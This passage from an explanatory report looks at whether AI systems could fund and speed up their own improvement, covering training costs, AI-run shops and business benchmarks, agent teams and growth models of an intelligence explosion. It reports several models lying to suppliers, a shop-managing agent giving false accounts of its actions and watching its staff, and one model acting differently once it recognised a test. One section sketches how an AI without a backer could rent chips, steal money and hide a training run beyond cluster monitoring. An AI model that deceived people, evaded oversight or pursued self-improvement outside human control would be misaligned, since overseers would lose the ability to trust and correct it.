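The $2 is an assumed rental price, and the total changes in proportion to it. The estimate covers only the final run and leaves out the experiments before it, failed runs, data and staff.

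Many recent models took less computing power than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that many used considerably fewer and that the count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan's disclosure did not cover every model, so Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as a reply to that post points out.

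Spending $139 million would not guarantee a model as good as Anthropic's. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not just to more computing power. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider who paid for the same number of operations and used published methods would probably get a weaker model.

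Starting from an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable chips can train these open-weight models further, which is called fine-tuning. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 125 chip-hours, and costs $250. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must generate many answers to each problem.

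The main cost of a harness is the agents' time. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor study, that time cost about $22.50 an hour, which is a rough guide to what other agent work might cost.

| Route | Chip-hours | Cost | What it improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $139 million | Everything the model learns |
| Training a new model with 10²⁵ operations | 6.9 million | $14 million | The same, on a smaller scale |
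| Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens | 125 | $250 | Particular skills of an existing model |
| 1,000 agent-hours of work on a harness | Included in the hourly rate | $22,500 | Tools, memory and instructions |

The cheaper methods also achieve less. Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, and a better harness can help it use the skills it already has, but neither is likely to turn a small open-weight model into a frontier one.

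### How well AI systems handle money

An AI system with a research budget would have to decide what to buy and notice when it was wasting money. Most of the evidence on whether AI can do this comes from AI systems running small shops.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shopkeeper, named Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

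For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better software, including a database of customers and orders, a record of what each item had cost, and a web browser. Claudius also had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the required research among the most useful changes. But the company changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each helped. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

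Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test an AI system in their newsroom, where it started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

A simulation allows a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year of trading. The model finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and good ones can go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

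The cost of running the model matters too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol finished the year with $14,428. After subtracting running costs and the original $500, Astra's profit is less than $400 higher than Sol's. An AI system choosing which models to employ on a limited budget would also have to weigh their performance against their running costs.

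More capable models have not always done better in business. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than the older Opus 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also ordered in quantities too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may be partly due to its suspicion that the business was not real.

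Several models raised their profits by lying. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were each about a fifth lower than what it had really paid. In another run, a supplier matched a discount that Opus 5.5 had invented. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Astra never lied, and it made the most money. In a real business, the owner could be legally responsible for what a model told suppliers.

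Andon Labs has since repeated the exercise with real money. On November 30, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The AI could start other agents to help, but it could not get help from people or contact potential customers who had not contacted it first.

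In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost about $2,740. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini made the other sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little.

Few new companies would be profitable after 77 hours, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the businesses would have failed. The shortage of customers is stronger evidence. These models can build a website and open for business in a day, but they had trouble finding something people would pay for and finding customers to buy it.

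A system managing a research budget inside an AI company would avoid some of these problems, because it would not need customers and few of the people it dealt with would be trying to trick it. It would still have to keep track of its spending for months and abandon projects that were not working. Vending-Bench is a better test of tracking spending than of abandoning projects. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse.

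### Hiring and managing people

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Ryan, writing for the trade site RetailWire, reports that Luna also had a company card, a phone number, email and access to the shop's security cameras. It chose what kind of shop to open, set the prices and advertised for staff.

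Luna interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers for the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that at a café Andon Labs also runs with AI, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. So an AI system can already carry out the steps of hiring someone. But Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay. They agreed to work for a legally established company, with an AI as their manager.

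Luna was worse at managing the shop than at recruiting. It made mistakes in the staff schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna gave false accounts of its actions, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so its details deserve some caution.

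In August, reports appeared that Luna had become the first AI manager to dismiss a worker. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) describes the event this way and says the shop lost a significant amount of money. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* gives a more complicated account. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, despite warnings and extra training. Andon Labs asked Luna to compare the attendance record with the shop's rules. Luna suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after people gave it further guidance. On this account, people both prompted and shaped the AI's recommendation.

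All these workers did jobs that a manager can check fairly easily, such as opening a shop on time. An AI system directing engineers or scientists would have to judge work that it might understand less well than they do. There is much less evidence that it could do this, and at AI companies people still mostly direct the AI.

In AI research, human workers would do physical work such as replacing failed equipment in a data centre. People also provide legal standing, because an AI system has to act through a person or company to sign a lease, open an account with a chip provider or take responsibility if something goes wrong. This limit affected Andon Labs' online businesses even though they had bank accounts, because GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service.

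People also provide judgement on matters outside research. In Project Vend, an engineer offered Claudius a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its boss, were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also responded to reports of shoplifting by trying to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

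These interventions worked because the people involved knew what the AI was doing and felt free to object. Claudius also could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. A worker who saw only one small task, or who depended on the AI for wages, would be a much weaker check.

People can also make an AI system's decisions worse if it relies on them for information and can't tell which of them to believe. One employee told Claudius, without proof, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the AI boss, and Claudius believed it. After further confusion, Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had become the real head of the business, and the project's organisers had to step in.

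### Directing large teams of agents

The evidence for what software can add is stronger. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it left out many steps that experts could fill in, and Lean, the program that checked the new proof, requires every step. Mathematicians expected the conversion to take years. The agents did it in 11 days, from August 7 to August 17, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

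The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Anthropic describes three ways in which it helped:

- **A map of the project.** Prove2Me recorded which theorems depended on which others. Agents could use the map to choose what to prove next, without having to remember the whole project.
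- **Separate files for statements and proofs.** An agent could use a theorem's statement without loading its proof, so checking took less time and computing power.
- **Descriptions in ordinary language.** Agents could search these to find results that others had already proved.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, says people and agents can use it to work on different parts of a proof at the same time. In the Fermat project, people did very little of the mathematics. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

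The agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which the final proof uses. They used an internal model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion tokens. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a price of $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. At that price, six billion tokens would cost $240,000, or about $8 per theorem. The full price would be higher, because customers also pay for the text a model reads.

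Much smaller projects can use the same approach. In three days, Anthropic researchers running agents on three ordinary Claude subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

The move to Prove2Me suggests that better coordination software can make a failing team of agents succeed, though it was not a controlled experiment. An AI system could write such software itself, at far less cost than training a new model.

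AI research would be harder to divide up in this way. The Fermat agents had a published proof to follow, and Lean rejected any step that did not hold, so agents could build on each other's theorems without having to trust each other. In AI research, a flawed experiment can look like a success, and other agents may waste weeks building on it. The team would need to check results before sharing them, which would often require another expensive experiment.

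Adding a manager is not enough either. Claudius's AI boss, Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. An agent that designed and ordered custom clothing was more useful, probably because it had a clearly separate job.

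AI companies already run agents on a much larger scale. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026). Automated monitors checked their actions in advance, and people supervised the work. If each agent cost $22.50 an hour, as in the weak-supervisor study, 30,000 of them would cost $675,000 an hour. Running them around the clock for nine days would cost more than the $139 million training run. This comparison is rough, because the hourly rate comes from an older model doing a different kind of work. But it suggests that the labour needed to find improvements could cost more than training the model that uses them.

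### A company's AI and an AI on its own

A leading AI company can afford the final training run. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to the research firm Sacra, which used the company's filing for its stock market listing. That is about $122 million a day, so a $139 million run costs little more than a day's revenue. The company also has the legal standing, staff and unpublished methods that money would not provide. If it gave an AI system all of these resources to build a successor, the main thing missing would be the system's own ability to do the work.

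Anthropic can also attach conditions to the resources it gives its agents. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The agents therefore have access to enormous resources but cannot use them however they like.

An AI system without a backer would have the freedom but very few of the resources. It might find enough chips to rent, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. But a provider would normally want a contract with a real customer before renting out 32,000 chips for three months, and the system would have to find the money. Even if it could match GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending-machine profit in the real world, it would need more than 9,000 machines to pay for the training run within a year.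 Theft might be quicker, but the system would then have to hide both the theft and the training run.

A system could afford to fine-tune a model on its own, but it would need the right weights. If it runs on a company's private model, it cannot retrain itself unless it obtains that model's weights. It could fine-tune an open-weight model instead, but the result might be less capable than the system that made it. It could improve its own harness, the software around the model, without access to the weights, though it would still depend on the company's model to run.

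Falling costs would help a lone system more than a company. If better methods cut the operations needed to train a given model tenfold, the final run in the estimate would cost $14 million and take about 3,200 chips for 90 days. The company would save about a day's revenue, while the lone system would need a far smaller and less conspicuous cluster. backslashN gives this as a reason that plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters may not work for long.

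For now the gap is very wide. Each of Andon Labs' online businesses started with $1,000, which would pay for four fine-tuning runs of the size in the table or less than a minute of the 90-day training run.

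## Whether gains would compound or fade

Once AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists built a simple model of these opposing effects to explain economic growth, and many recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion use some version of it.

### A growth law for AI research

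Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research work the software gets out of each chip, and let C be the compute available for research. The amount of AI labour, L, is then

L = C × A

If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, A doubles, and the same chips can run twice as many researchers.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that the pace of discovery depends on how many researchers there are and how much they have already discovered. For AI software, his formula is

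dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1 − b)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises, and k is a constant. The number a measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so economists usually assume a is at most 1. At 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b were 0, a fixed group of researchers could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. The higher b is, the faster that percentage falls as efficiency rises.

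With AI, the technology supplies its own researchers. Substituting C × A for L, as Ord does, gives

dA/dt = k × C^a × A^(1 + a − b)

In the last exponent, a comes from the growing workforce and b from the growing difficulty. Dividing both sides by A shows that, with C fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b), so each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Growth therefore speeds up without limit if a is greater than b, and slows down if a is less than b. If they are equal, growth is exponential, with A doubling at regular intervals.

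If a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the last, which is 13% less time. If the two values are swapped, the factor is 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer. The table compares these cases, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| | a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.5, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
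| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

Even in the slow case, efficiency rises a thousandfold in ten years and never stops rising. The company could hold off the slowdown by adding chips, because C appears in the law too. If C grew by a steady percentage each year, A would eventually grow by a steady percentage too. Jones explained long-run economic growth in a similar way, with a growing population in place of the chips.

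Other researchers usually quote the ratio a/b, which they call r. Growth speeds up when r is above 1, meaning a is greater than b, but r doesn't show how sharply. For example, r is 1.4 both when a is 0.7 and b is 0.5 and when a is 1.4 and b is 1.0, but each doubling is 13% shorter than the last in the first case and 24% shorter in the second.

Unlike I. J. Good's argument, which started from a machine of a certain intelligence, this model has no particular level of intelligence at which acceleration starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a related model that includes a delay before each gain takes effect. A very capable system could fall short of the threshold if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

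### What past progress suggests about the ratio

When efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, a/b would be 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research, with central figures between 1.2 and 1.9. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) listed two of these with other published estimates and a new one. The first two rows of the table are Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and the last is Tadepalli's. The chess figure comes from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

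| Field | Central estimate of a/b | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The data therefore fit both a loop that speeds up and one that fades.

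The data also have problems that wider ranges would not fix. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out some people who contributed to it, while a broad one includes people who did not. Most estimates also measure how much the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run the model, and nobody knows whether research affects training and running compute in the same way.

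Computing power also complicates the estimates, because it grew rapidly over the same years and some improvements help large models much more than small ones. According to Tadepalli, one study examined a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. A company that stopped adding chips might not get such gains again. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the ratio.

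Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the choice of data. Tadepalli divides the yearly growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, to get 1.07. Both rates are logarithmic, so a doubling counts as 0.69. The 0.92 pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the lowest would give a ratio of about 0.1, and using only the highest would give about 1.4. The periods also match poorly, since the staff figure mostly describes the years since late 2022, while the most relevant efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

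Chan and colleagues forecast that progress could become ten times faster in about 17 months, using averages from Ho and Whitfill's work of 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. An a above 1 means that doubling the researchers would more than double the pace of progress, as if they never got in one another's way. Lowering a to 1 while keeping the ratio of a to b the same makes b about 0.72 and delays the tenfold speed-up modestly, to about 23 months. A ratio below 1 would matter far more, because the speed-up would never come.

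### Doing more kinds of work

The growth law describes a company that has already automated all its research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when some tasks still need people. It separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI gets from a chip on tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

Progress keeps accelerating only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace, much as Amdahl's law implies. If capability alone improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate ratio for each, and both have to exceed 1.

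Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete, using METR's data. Long tasks are rarer than short ones in METR's collection, and Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of task lengths that each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, the capability ratio is 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. This suggests that AI is learning new research tasks fast enough, and that the cost of running it is the tighter limit.

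But the 60% comes from 96 tasks in a benchmark, which may not resemble the work inside an AI company. The calculation also treats the time a task takes as the only thing that makes it hard. Choosing a research direction might take an hour and still be beyond a system that can complete a week-long programming task.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. More usefully, the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

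### When experiments also need chips

Neither model includes the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers may have to wait for one another's results. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its ratio of compute to staff. A high value means the company can easily use one in place of the other. A value of 0 means it needs them in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry.

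A standard formula combines AI labour L and experiment compute E into total research effort F:

F = [w × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of experiments. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = E^w × L^(1 − w). The table gives total research effort, relative to the starting point, when experiment compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

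| Increase in AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort then levels off at an amount set by the experiments. From that point, adding workers no longer makes up for the problems getting harder, and growth slows even if a is greater than b.

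Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that a must exceed b. If σ is exactly 1, a × (1 − w) must exceed b. With equal weights, the earlier example of a = 0.7 and b = 0.5 fails this condition, because half of 0.7 is 0.35. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

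A low elasticity (σ) still allows a large speed-up before the loop stalls. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Even a fraction of that speed-up would fit years of progress into months. But with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, extra labour could at most double research effort.

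Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily replace each other.

A second version of the calculation gives the opposite answer. Frontier models were getting much larger, so an experiment near the frontier needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages did, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this version, extra AI labour would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

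Neither figure is secure. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to estimate some wages from job advertisements. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction would not matter if it were constant, but nobody knows whether it was. Epoch AI later estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs. One of Whitfill and Wu's own checks is also less reassuring than they suggest. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the 2.58 estimate fell below 1, to 0.89.

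Which of the two versions holds depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding both up. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they have to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments on the same chips, because the frontier model becomes more capable too and a near-frontier experiment still needs as much computing power as before. AI would then have to get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

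### How strong the whole loop is now

All these formulas require assumptions about how people, AI and chips work together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid some of them by asking how strongly a gain in efficiency feeds through to the next one. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no extra people or chips. It requires that

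return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the ratio a/b again. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and the inputs to research had each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Its scores rise fairly steadily as training compute multiplies, and from this they set the last term at about 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

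To see whether AI meets this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. They assumed that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit and that AI had since made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive.

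The fourfold figure is probably too high, because staff judged their own productivity. It also measures the effect on people's work, which is only one input to research. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate that efficiency, including improvements after pretraining, grows tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so a 9% effect would be enough. If AI made researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey, the effect would be about 4%, which would again be below the threshold.

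The effect of capability also seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore be much lower than the effect at the latest few. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calculation "very loose" and write that they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration". Whitfill also worked on the estimates of a/b and of σ, so these three pieces of evidence are less independent than they look.

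Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. If AI could improve only half of the training process, measured by compute, the other half would limit the gains once the improved half took almost no compute, as Amdahl's law describes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with new network designs.

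A METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model provides some evidence of this pattern. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on a run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the branches it can reach, after which a taller robot would help but more robots of the same height would not.

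More money can get around some of these limits. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build the next one. This loop can sustain progress when the software loop alone would fade, but only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres.

### Why a loop that takes time cannot reach infinity

The growth law also treats progress as continuous, with each gain immediately contributing to further progress. As a result, with a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 3.9 years. A would grow without limit as that date approached.

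Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, since some limit would intervene first. Ord also shows that the asymptote depends on assuming that improvement is continuous. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

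Whether gains arrive smoothly or in yearly steps can make a large difference. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If growth is smooth, A reaches infinity after one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes three million in the fifth year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite after any number of years.

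Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements for one. The generation times, added together, must come to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

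2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The loop would complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

An asymptote requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite total, which may not happen even if each round is shorter than the last. If the rounds took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote, even if each round multiplied A by an astronomical number. If the nth round took 1/n^1.01 years, the times would fall slightly faster and the total would be finite. Even small and shrinking gains can then produce an asymptote, as long as they add up without limit. The generation time therefore matters more than the size of the gains. A large gain does not necessarily shorten the next round, as Liu and colleagues also point out, because the new system may take just as long to train or longer to test.

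Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink all the way to zero. The fastest rounds change only the harness, and Ord expects those improvements to run out soon if the model stays the same. If no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, the first five doublings would still take just under four years, but every later one would take a month. Growth would then be exponential again, at about 4,000-fold a year.

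If each round improves A by a constant percentage, Ord expects progress to follow roughly this course. It starts at the exponential pace of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential for a time. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress settles at a new, much higher exponential pace, and it finally levels off as A nears some limit.

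Growth can be faster than exponential without heading for an asymptote. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year, compared with 3.1 times at a steady 10%. It would still be finite at every later date, although in many economic models the first three months of growth would be a sign of an asymptote.

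Growth could be dangerous even if it never becomes infinite. A loop that made progress ten times faster, and never accelerated again, would deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord's result is more useful as a warning that a few years of measurements cannot show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. A measured ratio above 1 is some evidence that growth will keep accelerating, but the ratio could change as the easier improvements run out.

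### Efficiency is not intelligence

The largest gap in these models is that A measures only how many AI researchers the chips can run and leaves out how good they are. Tadepalli points out that if research depended only on the total amount of labour, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model avoids this difficulty with quality for research as a whole but not within a single task. An AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as a cheaper way to do that task. The model also never reaches full automation, because some human work always remains. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the period after full automation and does include experiments, with a fixed amount of compute. But it makes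 AI labour proportional to the level of software, so it has the same difficulty with quality. Ord's theorem applies to any measure of progress, but it gives no estimate of how much each round would add.

Smarter researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, so limited compute would constrain them less and a fast loop would be more likely than these models predict. The models' estimates could also be too high, because an AI system could become much cheaper to run without getting better at work whose results nobody can check automatically.

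Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow abilities, so software efficiency could accelerate while medicine or management improved slowly. But a discovery made in the loop, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could improve the broad abilities too.

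Replacing efficiency with a measure of intelligence is difficult because there is no agreed scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line over time, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale can even create an asymptote. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its accuracy only reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's task-length measure could similarly go to infinity because a system had become perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection, even if it was still poor at learning new skills.

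## Whether AI has already sped up AI research

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends partly on how much AI already helps the people who build it. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Uplift can be larger than the speed-up in AI progress as a whole. A company's staff could have an uplift of 2 while its models improved only slightly faster than before, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for training runs.

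### Why uplift is hard to measure

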